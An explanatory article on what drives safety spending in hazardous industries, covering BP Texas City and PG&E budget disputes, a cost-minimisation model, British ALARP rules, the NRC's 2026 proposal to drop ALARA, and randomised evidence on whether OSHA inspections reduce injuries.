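# What determines how much firms in hazardous industries spend on safety

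## What is safety spending, and how much would a firm choose by itself?

Safety spending is the money, staff time and forgone output that a firm gives up to make accidents less likely or less harmful. Firms that run nuclear reactors, refineries, mines, airlines or oil wells set the amount each year through their budgets, maintenance schedules and staffing plans. A firm rarely bears all the damage from an accident. Economists call the part that falls on people other than the firm and its owners the external harm, which includes homes destroyed by a pipeline explosion and any injury to a worker that the firm does not fully compensate. Governments, courts, insurers, investors and customers all influence how much a firm spends, and researchers have tried for decades to find out how much each one matters.

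### What counts as safety spending

Some safety spending is easy to recognise. *The Effect of Firm Finances on Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2013) mentions machines with automatic kill switches, and synthetic fibre cable for hoisting, which costs more than steel but breaks less often. Much of the rest is not bought as safety equipment. A factory that spaces out its production lines needs a larger building. Staff produce nothing while they sit on a safety committee or attend training, so the firm hires more people or pays overtime. Alcoa, the aluminium company, accepted slower forklifts when it limited them to four miles an hour at one of its plants. Safety can also be a by-product of other spending, since a firm that replaces an old machine to raise output usually gets a safer one as well.

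Company accounts seldom separate safety spending from ordinary upkeep. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The CSB, the US federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, traced the refinery's budgets back to 1992. BP's analysts had used a figure for "total maintenance" that combined routine repairs, planned shutdowns for overhaul, and the capital spending needed to meet safety standards and keep the plant running safely. That total fell 41 percent between 1992 and 1999. It rose from 2000 to 2002, but this was a poor sign of greater safety effort, because the increase came mainly from equipment failures, repairs that ran over budget, and new energy and environmental projects.

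Few outsiders see even the total a US firm spends on worker safety, because firms do not have to disclose it and it is included in selling, general and administrative expenses, as Bradley, Mao and Zhang (2018) note in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* They found one company that gave a figure. Patterson-UTI, an oil drilling contractor, said its spending on worker safety from 2001 to 2010 equaled 7 percent of its total income.

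California is an exception. Its Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) requires the gas and electricity company PG&E to report its spending against the amounts the regulator authorised, but the category is "safety, reliability and maintenance", with no separate figure for safety. The CPUC's *2024 Pacific Gas and Electric Company Risk Spending Accountability Report Review* (2025) records a complaint from the commission's own consumer advocates that PG&E had underspent by $101 million over five years on replacing worn overhead power lines, and had then overspent by about $220 million in 2024 alone on emergency replacements. They argued that the underspending had caused the emergencies. If they are right, the higher spending in 2024 resulted from too little safety spending earlier.

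Even with access to a firm's books, analysts can disagree about how much it spent on safety. After a PG&E gas transmission pipeline exploded in San Bruno in 2010 and killed eight people, the CPUC hired Overland Consulting to audit the company. Overland first reported that PG&E had diverted tens of millions of dollars from maintaining its transmission pipes, according to Claims Journal's *Audit Reveals California Utility Didn't Spend $50M for Safety* (2013). A later Overland report concluded that from 1999 to 2010 PG&E had left unspent more than $50 million meant for its smaller distribution lines, according to the Associated Press's *Audit* (2013). Brattle's *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures* examined 12 years of the transmission business and found spending at or above the authorised level throughout. It attributed the disagreement to differences in method and deficiencies in the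 audit.

### Everyday injuries and rare disasters

Occupational safety means preventing everyday injuries to workers, such as falls and vehicle accidents. Process safety means preventing rare explosions, meltdowns and releases of hazardous material. The two require different work. Process safety depends on inspecting pipes for corrosion, testing alarms and analysing what could go wrong when someone changes a design, and a firm can do well at one kind while letting the other deteriorate.

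After the Texas City explosion, BP appointed an outside panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP had greatly reduced personal injuries and had mistaken this improvement for a sign that its refineries were under control. The CSB found the same pattern at Texas City. A study that BP commissioned in 2002 rated the refinery's personal safety as excellent, but also counted more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years and warned of a major accident. In 2004 the refinery expanded a programme in which workers watched one another for unsafe behaviour, and they logged 48,000 observations. The programme seldom covered the equipment or management systems on which process safety depends.

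A worker who knows that a job is dangerous can ask for higher wages, which makes the employer bear part of the cost of the expected harm. Residents near a refinery get no wages from it, so the firm bears the cost of their losses only if a court, a regulator or public anger forces it to.

### The firm's own calculation

In the standard economic model, a firm that cares only about its own costs chooses its yearly safety spending x to minimize x + p(x)L, where p(x) is the chance of an accident that year and L is the loss the firm bears if one happens. More spending lowers p, but each extra million lowers it by less than the million before. Shavell (2005) sets out the model in this form in *Liability for Accidents* and credits its basic results to Brown (1973). The best level of spending for society minimizes the same sum with L replaced by the total harm H, which includes harm to outsiders.

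Take a refinery where p(x) = 0.02·e^(−x/10), with x in millions of dollars. With no safety spending the chance of a disaster is 2 percent a year, and every $10 million of yearly spending cuts that chance by about 63 percent. The firm's total cost is x + 0.02·e^(−x/10)·L. Spending stops paying at the point where one more million saves exactly one million in expected losses, that is, where 0.002·L·e^(−x/10) = 1. Solving for x gives

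x = 10·ln(0.002L), with L also in millions.

Now suppose a disaster would do $2 billion of harm in all.

| Loss that reaches the firm (L) | Yearly safety spending (x) | Yearly chance of disaster (p) | Yearly cost to society (x + p × $2 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 million | $1.8 million | 1.7% | $35.2 million |
| $1 billion | $6.9 million | 1.0% | $26.9 million |
| $2 billion | $13.9 million | 0.5% | $23.9 million |

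The top row shows a firm that would lose its plant and some months of output, worth $600 million in all, but would pay nothing to anyone else. It spends $1.8 million a year on safety. A firm that bears half of the $2 billion harm spends $6.9 million. Another million would reduce expected harm to society by about $2 million but save the firm only $1 million, so it stops there. A firm spends $13.9 million, the amount society would choose, only when it bears the whole $2 billion. A firm that would lose less than $500 million spends nothing.

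Spending also rises slowly with the loss L. Each doubling of L adds $6.9 million to spending and halves the chance of disaster. This pattern depends on the curve assumed here, and nobody knows the true curve for a real refinery. But any firm whose safety spending has diminishing returns will spend less when it bears less of the harm.

Nearly every outside pressure on a firm works by changing L or by fixing x directly. A regulator that orders a refinery to install a flare, a device that burns off escaping gas, fixes part of x whatever losses the firm expects. Fines for broken rules make a low x expensive even in years without an accident. Lawsuits raise L. Under strict liability a firm pays for harm however careful it was, so L equals H, and Shavell shows that the firm then chooses the level of care that is best for society. Under negligence it pays only if its care was inadequate, so it spends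 just enough to avoid liability, which leads to the same level of care if the courts know what that level is. Legal caps on liability lower L, and so does a shortage of assets, because a firm cannot pay out more than it owns. Insurance replaces the uncertain L with a yearly premium, which encourages safety spending only if the premium falls when the firm becomes safer. Customers who leave and investors who sell also raise L.

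None of these pressures is likely to close the gap alone. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) argues that regulators know too little about each firm's risks to set the right level of safety spending, while liability gives firms too weak an incentive because victims may not sue and firms may not be able to pay. He concludes that using both is generally better than using either alone.

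The model assumes that a firm knows p, though managers may misjudge it, and sets each budget by weighing cost against risk. Texas City's budgets were set differently. In 1999, the CSB reports, BP's chief executive told all the company's businesses to cut cash costs by at least 25 percent from their 1998 level. The target was the same for every refinery, however close it was to a disaster. The head of one refinery thought the cut unsafe and refused to make all of it, but Texas City came close to the target by trimming, among other things, inspection staff, training courses and fire drills. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel could not establish, however, that the company had ever intentionally withheld money from safety projects to save costs.

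People can also spend more on safety than the model predicts. Angelova, Attanasi and Hiriart (2012), in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, ran a laboratory experiment in which participants could pay a small sum to cut the chance of an accident from 5 to 1 percent. If an accident happened, another person in the room stood to lose money. Under a rule of no liability, the model predicts that participants will pay nothing, but many paid anyway. Participants who can see their possible victims are in a very different position from a refinery's budget committee, so the result is weak evidence about firms. Still, it is a reason not to assume that safety spending falls to zero wherever there is no liability.

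### How researchers measure what they cannot see

Angelova and her colleagues studied safety investment in the laboratory because, they wrote, it "is not observable in the field". A few researchers have found direct figures. Viscusi (1979), in *The Impact of Occupational Safety and Health Regulation*, used data on health and safety investment by whole industries from 1972 to 1975. Most others use indirect measures. Van Rooij and Brownlee (2021), in *Does Tort Deter?*, reviewed research on whether lawsuits prevent harm and found that most of it relied on indicators of damage and didn't directly observe what anyone did to prevent it.

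Disasters are too rare for researchers to estimate p by counting them. Suppose two companies each have ten refineries on the curve above, and one spends $6.9 million a year on each refinery while the other spends $13.9 million. After ten years, the low spender has a 37 percent chance of having had no disaster, against 61 percent for the high spender, so a decade without a disaster is weak evidence that a company is careful. Smaller incidents are more common, but researchers see only the ones firms record. Eight incidents had occurred in the same part of the Texas City unit before it exploded. According to the CSB, three of them appear in no BP database, and BP investigated only two as safety incidents. A firm that records its near misses, the events that could have become accidents but did not, may look less safe than one that hides them.

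Injury data are plentiful and fairly reliable, but they measure occupational safety. Recorded violations depend on where inspectors go and what the rules cover, and they can move in the opposite direction from injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw found more injuries at firms with more debt, whereas an earlier study by Filer and Golbe found that such firms broke fewer safety rules. The findings may conflict because the studies measured different outcomes, although the earlier study was also small and did not control for lasting differences between workplaces. Emissions are useful for studying pollution, but a plant can reduce its routine releases without becoming less likely to explode. Equipment is easy to count, but it may not work. At Texas City, managers let a unit start up with several of its level gauges and alarms malfunctioning.

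Some researchers have tried to estimate safety spending from company accounts. Bradley and colleagues predicted each firm's general expenses from its sales and number of employees, and treated the difference between actual and predicted expenses as safety spending. Using a similar method, Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found unusual cuts in discretionary expenses and higher injury rates at firms that had only just met analysts' profit forecasts. These estimates include much besides safety spending, so a firm that cut its advertising would look as if it had cut its safety budget.

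Whatever outcome researchers measure, they still have to show that a particular pressure changed it. One common method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group affected by a new rule with the change in a similar group that was not affected. Suppose a state begins to fine refineries for late inspections, and leaks there fall from 10 a year to 6. In a neighbouring state without the rule, leaks fall from 10 to 8. Leaks fell by two more in the first state, so the estimated effect of the fines is two fewer leaks a year. The estimate is sound only if leaks in both states would have moved together without the fines, which researchers test by checking whether they did so in earlier years. Bradley and colleagues used the method on firms that lost coverage from stock analysts because a brokerage house had closed or merged, for reasons unrelated to the firms' safety.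 Injury rates at these firms' workplaces rose by about a third relative to similar workplaces.

An event study measures how far a share price departs from its expected path in the days after an event. Suppose an oil company's shares normally rise and fall in step with the market. On the day after an explosion, the market drops 1 percent and the company's shares drop 5 percent. The unexplained fall is 4 percent, which is a $2 billion loss to the owners if the company was worth $50 billion. This is an estimate of L, the loss that reaches the firm, and not of x. It is rough because other news may break on the same day, and investors may also be marking the company down for future accidents and regulations they now expect.

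## How do regulators set the amount that a firm must spend?

Regulators usually set spending indirectly, by requiring certain equipment, procedures or a maximum level of risk, and the firm spends whatever it costs to comply. Some rules are fixed technical standards, such as a requirement to install a flare. British law also puts a general duty on firms to keep reducing risk until the next measure would cost far more than the harm it prevents. In the United States, agencies themselves weigh costs against benefits before they impose a major rule. Whether firms obey depends partly on inspections and fines.

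### Fixed technical standards

American nuclear rules contain many fixed standards. A worker's radiation dose must normally stay below 5 rem a year, compared with about 0.01 rem from a chest X-ray. According to Kriha, Hill and Craddock's *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), an operator must train workers it expects to receive more than 0.1 rem a year and monitor the doses of those it expects to receive more than 0.5 rem. An inspector can check compliance with rules like these from records, and the operator knows in advance what it has to buy.

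A fixed standard doesn't suit every firm because firms face different risks. Society's best level of spending at the refinery described earlier was $13.9 million a year, because a disaster there would do $2 billion of harm. At a remote site with the same accident curve, a disaster would do only $600 million of harm. If a regulator required every refinery to spend $13.9 million, spending plus expected harm at the remote site would total $16.9 million a year, compared with $11.8 million if it spent the $1.8 million that suits its own risk. Fixed standards also give firms that already meet them no legal reason to buy better equipment when it becomes available.

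### The British duty: as low as reasonably practicable

Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to control risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Specialists call the resulting level of risk ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal defined "reasonably practicable" in 1949 in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a judgment against the body that ran Britain's nationalised mines. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) quotes the definition in *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its inspectors. The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, and may refuse a measure only by showing "a gross disproportion between them".

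An ordinary cost-benefit test recommends a measure when its benefits exceed its costs. Under ALARP a firm must often adopt a measure that costs more than its benefits, and it has to prove its case if it refuses. In symbols, it may refuse only if

C > D × B,

where C is the cost of the measure, B is the money value of the deaths, injuries and other harm prevented, and D is the disproportion factor. The firm subtracts from C anything the measure saves it, such as damage to its own plant.

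Neither Parliament nor the courts have fixed D. HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis give rules of thumb that its nuclear inspectors took from the 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. Costs may be up to 3 times the benefits for risks to workers, 2 times for low risks to the public and 10 times for high risks to the public. HSE's inspectors of other major hazards use similar figures. HSE says it has no formula for deciding when costs are grossly disproportionate to benefits, and that the permitted ratio rises with the risk.

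On the refinery's curve, the amount the firm must spend depends heavily on D. Suppose the firm would lose $600 million in a disaster, outsiders would suffer the other $1.4 billion, and the firm keeps adding safety measures until the next one fails the test. If D is 1, it spends $13.9 million a year, which is the best amount for society. If D is 3, it spends $22.6 million, and if D is 10, it spends $33.7 million. With D at 10, the yearly chance of disaster falls below 0.1 percent, but spending and expected harm together cost society $35.1 million a year, almost the same as when the firm spent only $1.8 million. A factor as high as 10 therefore makes sense only if analysts tend to underestimate risk, or if people mind a disaster more than the money value of its casualties suggests.

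Most firms never do a cost-benefit analysis, because HSE settles most cases by comparing a firm's precautions with recognised good practice, meaning the standards that it has accepted as satisfying the law after discussion with employers, unions and others. A firm that wants to do something else must show that it works at least as well. Formal cost-benefit analysis matters mainly in high-hazard industries and for new technology, where good practice may be missing or incomplete.

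### From an explosion to a catastrophe

UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline industry group's copy of draft HSE guidance, includes HSE's worked example of a chemical plant with 25 years left to run. An explosion would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200, and analysts put its chance at 1 in 100,000 a year.

The calculation needs a value of preventing a fatality, which is the total amount people will pay for small cuts in risk that add up to one fewer death. The draft uses £1.25 million for a fatality, £140,000 for a serious injury and £11,000 for a slight one.

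1. The deaths would cost 20 × £1.25 million = £25 million.
2. The serious injuries would cost 40 × £140,000 = £5.6 million, and the slight ones 200 × £11,000 = £2.2 million.
3. The explosion would therefore do £32.8 million of harm to people.
4. Multiplying by the yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 gives an expected harm of £328 a year.
5. Over 25 years this comes to £8,200, the benefit of removing the risk entirely.
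6. With a disproportion factor of 10, the firm might have to spend up to about £82,000.

HSE left discounting out of the example to keep it simple. Its guidance says to discount future safety benefits at 1.5 percent a year, which would lower the £8,200 to about £6,800. It discounts costs at a higher rate, 3.5 percent, because it assumes that people value safety more as they grow richer.

The same steps give a small figure for a rare catastrophe. Suppose a plant has a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that would kill 1,000 people, and assume a more modern value of £2 million for each death prevented. The accident would do £2 billion of harm, but the expected harm is only £2,000 a year, or £50,000 over 25 years. Even a factor of 10 justifies spending only £500,000 to remove the risk altogether. A £50 million containment building would pass the test only with a factor of 1,000,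 and according to the draft guidance, a factor above 10 is unlikely.

### Objections to the test, and HSE's replies

The result depends directly on the accident's probability, which is usually the least certain number in the calculation. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of major hazards, accepts that estimates of how often an accident will happen may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. For the accident that would kill 1,000 people, an error of that size would change the result as follows.

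| Yearly chance of the accident | Expected harm over 25 years | Most the firm must spend, with a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | £5,000 | £50,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | £50,000 | £500,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | £500,000 | £5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | £5 million | £50 million |

The firm estimates the chance of an accident, and HSE assesses the estimate. A company considering a £3 million blast wall need not build it if it puts the chance of an explosion at one in a million, but must build it if it puts the chance at one in 100,000. The plant's history cannot show which estimate is right, because under either one the plant would almost certainly run for 25 years without an explosion.

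HSE responds by putting the burden of uncertainty on the firm. Inspectors expect cautious estimates and a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation with different inputs. According to the checklist, if an input could be wrong by a factor of three, a cost of less than three times the limit is not a compelling reason to refuse a measure. By the same reasoning, the company that refused the wall could not justify its refusal by the cost, because the wall costs six times the £500,000 limit but the estimate of probability could be wrong by a factor of ten. When serious harm is plausible and the science is too uncertain to rule a measure out, HSE tells inspectors to require any measure that looks reasonable on its face. This approach works well if inspectors know how uncertain an estimate is and are willing to argue with the firm's analysts.

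HSE usually forbids firms from using a cost-benefit analysis to justify removing a precaution or never adopting a standard one. The analysis cannot be the only argument that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable, and a firm cannot use it to avoid a specific legal duty, fall short of good practice or defend an intolerable risk. HSE lets firms relax controls only in exceptional cases, such as when new evidence shows that a substance is much less toxic than people thought. But a firm may drop a voluntary standard that went beyond good practice, and HSE accepts that upgrading an old plant to modern standards may cost too much.

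These protections are weakest for unusual hazards. HSE says that good practice may not exist for some of the hazards it regulates, and that most guidance for onshore industries does not adequately cover risks to the public. A firm with a new technology and a remote chance of killing many people would have few accepted standards to follow, so its precautions would depend more on the calculation, which is least reliable for such risks. HSE can allow for this by giving more weight to accidents that would kill many people at once, but inspectors judge how much.

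### American cost-benefit tests

In the United States, the agency usually has to justify the cost of a rule. In 1981 President Reagan ordered executive agencies not to regulate unless the benefits to society exceeded the costs. President Clinton replaced that order in 1993 but still required agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of significant rules, including those that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. For decades these orders did not bind the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, because it was an independent agency, but it followed similar procedures. In 2025 President Trump extended Clinton's order to independent agencies.

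The NRC can order whatever it considers necessary for adequate protection of the public. To demand more from an existing reactor, it must show that the change would substantially increase protection and that the benefits justify the cost, as it explains in its 2022 report on valuing radiation doses. If a modification cost $3 million and prevented $1 million of expected harm, the NRC could not normally order it as an extra improvement. A British inspector could require it wherever the risk warranted a factor above 3, unless the firm proved the cost grossly disproportionate.

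The difference in spending is smaller than this suggests, because American agencies place a higher value on preventing a death. The NRC uses a value of a statistical life of $9.0 million, in 2014 dollars. If 100,000 people would each pay $90 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. The NRC's value is roughly three times HSE's 2003 figure, after adjusting for inflation and exchange rates. An American test without a disproportion factor can therefore require about as much spending per life as a British test with a factor of 3.

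In practice, American agencies have not applied a single price. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published estimates for 587 ways of preventing early death in the United States. Some of these measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $19,000 per year of life for medical measures, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million for control of toxic substances. At those medians, the same money would have saved nearly 60 times as many years of life if spent on preventing injuries rather than controlling toxic substances.

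That comparison is 30 years old and uses published estimates of cost and lives saved, with no data on what firms later spent. Its 587 measures also include many that no regulator had imposed on a firm. Some individual rules were still expensive. The NCPA, a free-market think tank, gives the example of controls on radioactive emissions from plants that refine phosphorus, which cost $2.8 million a year and would save at most one life in a decade. That is at least $28 million per life saved, compared with the $3 million per life that the NRC adopted in 1995.

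### Radiation and the price of a rem

For radiation, American law has long combined a fixed limit with a duty that resembles ALARP. Since the 1970s the NRC has expected operators to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which means making every reasonable effort to stay as far below the legal limits as is practical given the cost and available technology. ALARA is based on the linear no-threshold model, which, as Zhang explains in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (2026), assumes that the added risk of cancer is proportional to the dose and that no dose is small enough to be safe. If that is right, every reduction in dose lowers the risk, so operators need a way to decide when to stop.

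Regulators can limit how much a firm must spend by setting a price on each unit of radiation dose avoided. A person-rem is one rem received by one person, or a thousandth of a rem received by each of 1,000 people. NRC (2022) multiplied the $9.0 million value of a statistical life by a 5.8-in-10,000 risk of fatal cancer per person-rem, which gives about $5,200. Suppose 20 workers would each receive 0.5 rem during a repair, and temporary shielding would halve their doses. The shielding would avert 5 person-rem, worth $26,000, so it is worth buying if it costs less than that. The price is uncertain, and the NRC suggests testing decisions with figures from $2,600 to $7,800. When the NRC first needed a price, in 1975, published estimates ranged from $10 to $980, and it adopted $1,000 as an interim measure.

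Operators often spend more than the official price. The 2022 report attributes this, at least at power reactors, to labour costs, since workers who approach their dose limit cannot do more radiation work and averting a dose therefore saves the operator money. By July 2026 the NRC was emphasising another cause, arguing in its proposed rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, that ALARA had turned from a test of reasonableness into an expectation that operators would use any available means of reducing doses, with no clear stopping point. Removing ALARA will change little if labour costs explain most of the extra spending, but operators may cut back if the cause is fear of the regulator.

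The proposal followed a May 2025 order by President Trump that told the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the linear model. The NRC kept the linear model, because it found no agreed replacement, and kept the main dose limits. It proposed to replace ALARA with a "graded approach", in which precautions increase as doses pass set thresholds. The training and monitoring rules at 0.1 and 0.5 rem would remain as two of the steps. An operator could justify declining further protection by comparing its cost with a price such as $5,200 per person-rem. The proposal would also loosen some ceilings. A worker could receive up to 10 rem in one year if the total over five years stayed within 25, and the constraint on the public's yearly dose from a plant's radioactive emissions would rise from 0.010 to 0.025 rem.

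Supporters of the change want predictable rules. Nieh, the NRC's chairman, argues in *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era* that designers of new reactors need to know what they must build, and that they can't know this if the expectation to lower doses is open-ended. Trying to reduce small doses can also do harm. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, gave the example of a respirator that slows a worker down and causes heat stress more dangerous than the radiation it blocks (McDermott, *Nuclear regulators want to eliminate a foundational safety principal*, 2026).

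Opponents answer that ALARA already allows for cost. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told McDermott that the NRC should improve it instead of abolishing it. The NRC took a similar view in 2021, when it rejected petitions against ALARA because operators had to take reasonable measures, not reach the lowest possible dose. Higley, who liked parts of the proposal, was concerned that it kept the workers' limit at 5 rem a year, while the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends an average of 2. Under ALARA, average doses have stayed well below the American limit. Based on the NRC's risk figure, a worker who received 5 rem would face an added 0.3 percent chance of dying from cancer. The NRC also cites an analysis that found any safe threshold would be no higher than 1 rem.

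The whole package, including lighter reporting rules, would save the industry a modest $9.53 million a year, by the NRC's estimate. At $5,200 per person-rem, an extra 1,800 person-rem a year across all licensees would cancel that saving, and a smaller increase would do so if the dollar value were updated for inflation. In Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), Amir Bahadori, a radiation scientist at Kansas State University, calls the savings "quite small" and adds that workers might demand higher pay if their doses rose. The industry's trade association says its members will keep working to reduce doses, and they have some reason to, since work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive. Nobody yet has data on what operators would do without the rule.

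The NRC took public comments until 31 August 2026 and said it expected to finish the rule within months. The rule was still a proposal when Brumfiel (2026) reported on it on 27 August in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, and news coverage up to mid-October mentioned no final rule. The Department of Energy, which regulates its own reactors and some run by contractors, had already dropped ALARA in 2025 without a public rulemaking.

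## Do inspections and fines make firms safer?

Inspections modestly reduce everyday injuries at the workplaces inspectors visit. In programmes that picked workplaces for inspection by lottery, inspections reduced injuries by an estimated 4 to 9 percent over the next few years. It is uncertain whether larger fines add to the effect, and there is hardly any evidence on whether inspections prevent disasters.

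Safety inspectors tend to visit dangerous workplaces, so inspections can look harmful when inspected workplaces are compared with others. Comparing a workplace with its own past can make inspections look more effective than they are. If a warehouse that averages five injuries a year has ten in a bad year and is inspected as a result, injuries will probably fall back to about five the next year even if the inspection has no effect. Choosing which workplaces to inspect by lottery removes both distortions, because only chance then determines which ones are inspected.

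### What happened when a lottery chose the workplaces

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) studied firms in hazardous Californian industries from 1996 to 2006. It compared 409 workplaces that the state had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that it had not picked. Injuries were counted from claims on workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees. Relative to the comparison group, injuries fell by 9.4 percent and the cost of claims fell by 26 percent. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95 percent confidence intervals of 2 to 18 percent for injuries and 8 to 51 percent for costs. Inspected firms had no detectable loss of jobs or sales and were no more likely to close.

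The comparison was only partly random. The researchers did not have the list from which the state had drawn firms, so they built the comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and other characteristics. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip firms that had been selected at random. Reviewers for the US Department of Labor therefore rated the causal evidence as moderate. Injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, so the reviewers were still confident that inspections caused at least part of the fall in injuries.

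The same three researchers later studied a better lottery, run by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that sets and enforces workplace safety rules. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA made a yearly list of the roughly 3,500 workplaces with the highest reported injury rates, and a second list of the next 7,000. For every 100 full-time workers, workplaces on the first list averaged 12.8 injuries a year that led to time off, restricted work or a transfer, compared with 2.3 in private business as a whole. Most local offices could not inspect every workplace on a list, so OSHA's software chose workplaces at random. An inspector then arrived unannounced, searched the site for hazards, and discussed with managers the hazards and the strengths and weaknesses of their safety system. If the inspector found violations, OSHA sent a citation a few weeks later, usually with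 a fine.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used a lottery that chose workplaces for inspection. It counted injuries as serious if they kept a worker away from work, and estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 of them over the next five years, a fall of 9 percent. An earlier analysis of the same lottery, which followed a plan registered in advance and covered 13,251 workplaces over four years, found a smaller effect. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research, reports that injuries fell by 3 percent at the workplaces the lottery chose and by 4 percent at those inspectors actually visited. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a result at least this large about 7 percent of the time, so the foundation called the finding highly suggestive but not yet strong.

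Some of the gap between 4 and 9 percent arises because the lottery did not fully determine which workplaces were inspected. Within four years, inspectors had visited about 80 percent of the workplaces it chose and 24 percent of the others. Dividing the 3 percent fall by this 56-point difference gives an effect of about 5 percent per inspection. The rest of the gap must come from other changes in the analysis, such as the extra year of follow-up, so 9 percent is better read as the top of a range.

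Even the low estimate of injuries prevented would justify the roughly $3,400 that an inspection cost OSHA. Johnson and colleagues estimate that a serious injury costs workers, employers and everyone else a total of $53,529 in 2018 dollars. Preventing 2.4 injuries is worth about $128,000, and preventing 0.8, the number in the earlier analysis, is worth about $43,000. Neither figure subtracts what the firm spent on removing hazards, which nobody measured.

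A third study, Li and Singleton's *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (2017), compared workplaces just above and just below the injury-rate cutoffs for OSHA's list. In one year, for example, the top list included workplaces with more than 15 injuries per 100 workers, while those just below that rate were usually left off. Inspections lowered the rate of injuries that led to time off, restricted work or a transfer by 20 percent in the following calendar year, but had no detectable effect after that. The reduction was clearest in manufacturing and weaker in health services. Consultants who had used the same method on a single year of data had found no significant effect, and neither did Li and Singleton when they looked at that year alone.

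Both federal studies rely on injuries that employers report themselves, and an inspected employer may report fewer injuries rather than prevent them. In the 1980s, OSHA inspectors would end a visit if the site's injury log showed a low rate, and Ruser and Smith estimated that this led firms to underreport injuries by 5 to 14 percent. A bias of that size could account for the whole effect in the lottery studies. Johnson and colleagues tried to limit it by counting only serious injuries, which are harder to hide, and by repeating the analysis without workplaces that OSHA had ever cited for poor records. Li and Singleton found that later inspections led to record-keeping citations at only about 0.3 percent of workplaces, with almost no difference between those above the cutoff and those below it. The Californian study is less exposed to this problem because its injury figures came from insurance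 claims.

### Why reviewers disagree

Cochrane, a network best known for reviews of medical evidence, published *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries* (2013), which covers 23 studies. The reviewers concluded that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but not the short term, and that the effect of fines is uncertain. They rated the quality of the evidence low to very low, though other reviewers have called the evidence for several enforcement tools strong.

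One reason for the difference is how reviewers grade studies. The Cochrane team marked down any study with serious limitations and judged that all 23 had them. Only two were randomised trials, while twelve followed firms over time without random assignment. A reviewer who asks whether several reasonable studies agree can reach a more confident verdict on the same literature. Reviewers also count different outcomes. A firm that fixes a missing guard rail after a citation improves its compliance whether or not anyone would have fallen, so reviewers who count compliance will find more successes than those who count only injuries. The Cochrane review also appeared before the federal lottery results.

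Many studies look only at inspections that ended in a fine. *OSHA's Role in Promoting Occupational Safety and Health* (Leeth, 2012) collects their results. Gray and Scholz found that an inspection with a penalty reduced injuries by a cumulative 22 percent over four years in the early 1980s. Gray and Mendeloff found reductions of 19 percent for 1979 to 1985, 12 percent for 1987 to 1991 and a statistically insignificant 1 percent for 1992 to 1998, and could not explain the decline. For small and medium-sized firms in Pennsylvania from 1998 to 2005, Haviland and colleagues found a 19 percent reduction when they counted penalties from the current and previous year, but 4 percent when they counted four years.

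An inspection that finds a violation gives the firm something to fix, so it could plausibly have a larger effect. But fined workplaces are not a random sample, and some will have had an unusually bad year, like the warehouse above. The lottery studies are therefore a better guide, although they combine visits that found serious hazards with visits that found nothing.

### Are the fines too small to matter?

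Economists sceptical of OSHA argue that its fines are tiny beside the other costs of an injury. Leeth calculates that at the end of the 1970s a typical firm had less than a 1 percent chance of being inspected each year, and that an inspection produced about two citations, with an average penalty of at most $200 each. The expected fine for breaking the rules was about $4 a year, so a firm that cared only about money would ignore any rule that cost more than that to obey. Viscusi's 1979 study of industry data found no significant effect of OSHA on injuries. His 1986 update, which covered more years, found that inspections had cut injuries by 1.5 to 3.6 percent but that the size of penalties had made no difference.

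Leeth's figures for 2010 show how much larger the other payments are.

| Cost to American employers in 2010 | Amount | Relative to OSHA fines |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA fines | under $150 million | 1 |
| Workers' compensation | nearly $72 billion | about 480 times |
| Extra wages for risky jobs | $50 billion to $100 billion | about 330 to 670 times |

These totals exaggerate the difference in incentives. A firm's safety spending depends on how much each payment falls when the firm becomes safer, and much of the $72 billion does not fall. The smallest firms, for example, pay a workers' compensation rate based on their industry's injuries, not their own. Fines, by contrast, are charged to firms that break rules. Still, the adjustment for this difference would have to be enormous to make fines the stronger incentive.

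The lottery studies are hard to reconcile with the view that firms respond only to money. In *The evidence is in*, a trade-press article on the Californian results, the economist Foley calls the effect "surprisingly strong given how weak OSHA penalties are" and puts the average penalty at $500 or $600. The average inspected employer in California saved about $355,000 in injury costs. If firms had already weighed costs against risks correctly, hardly any would have needed an inspector to find such savings.

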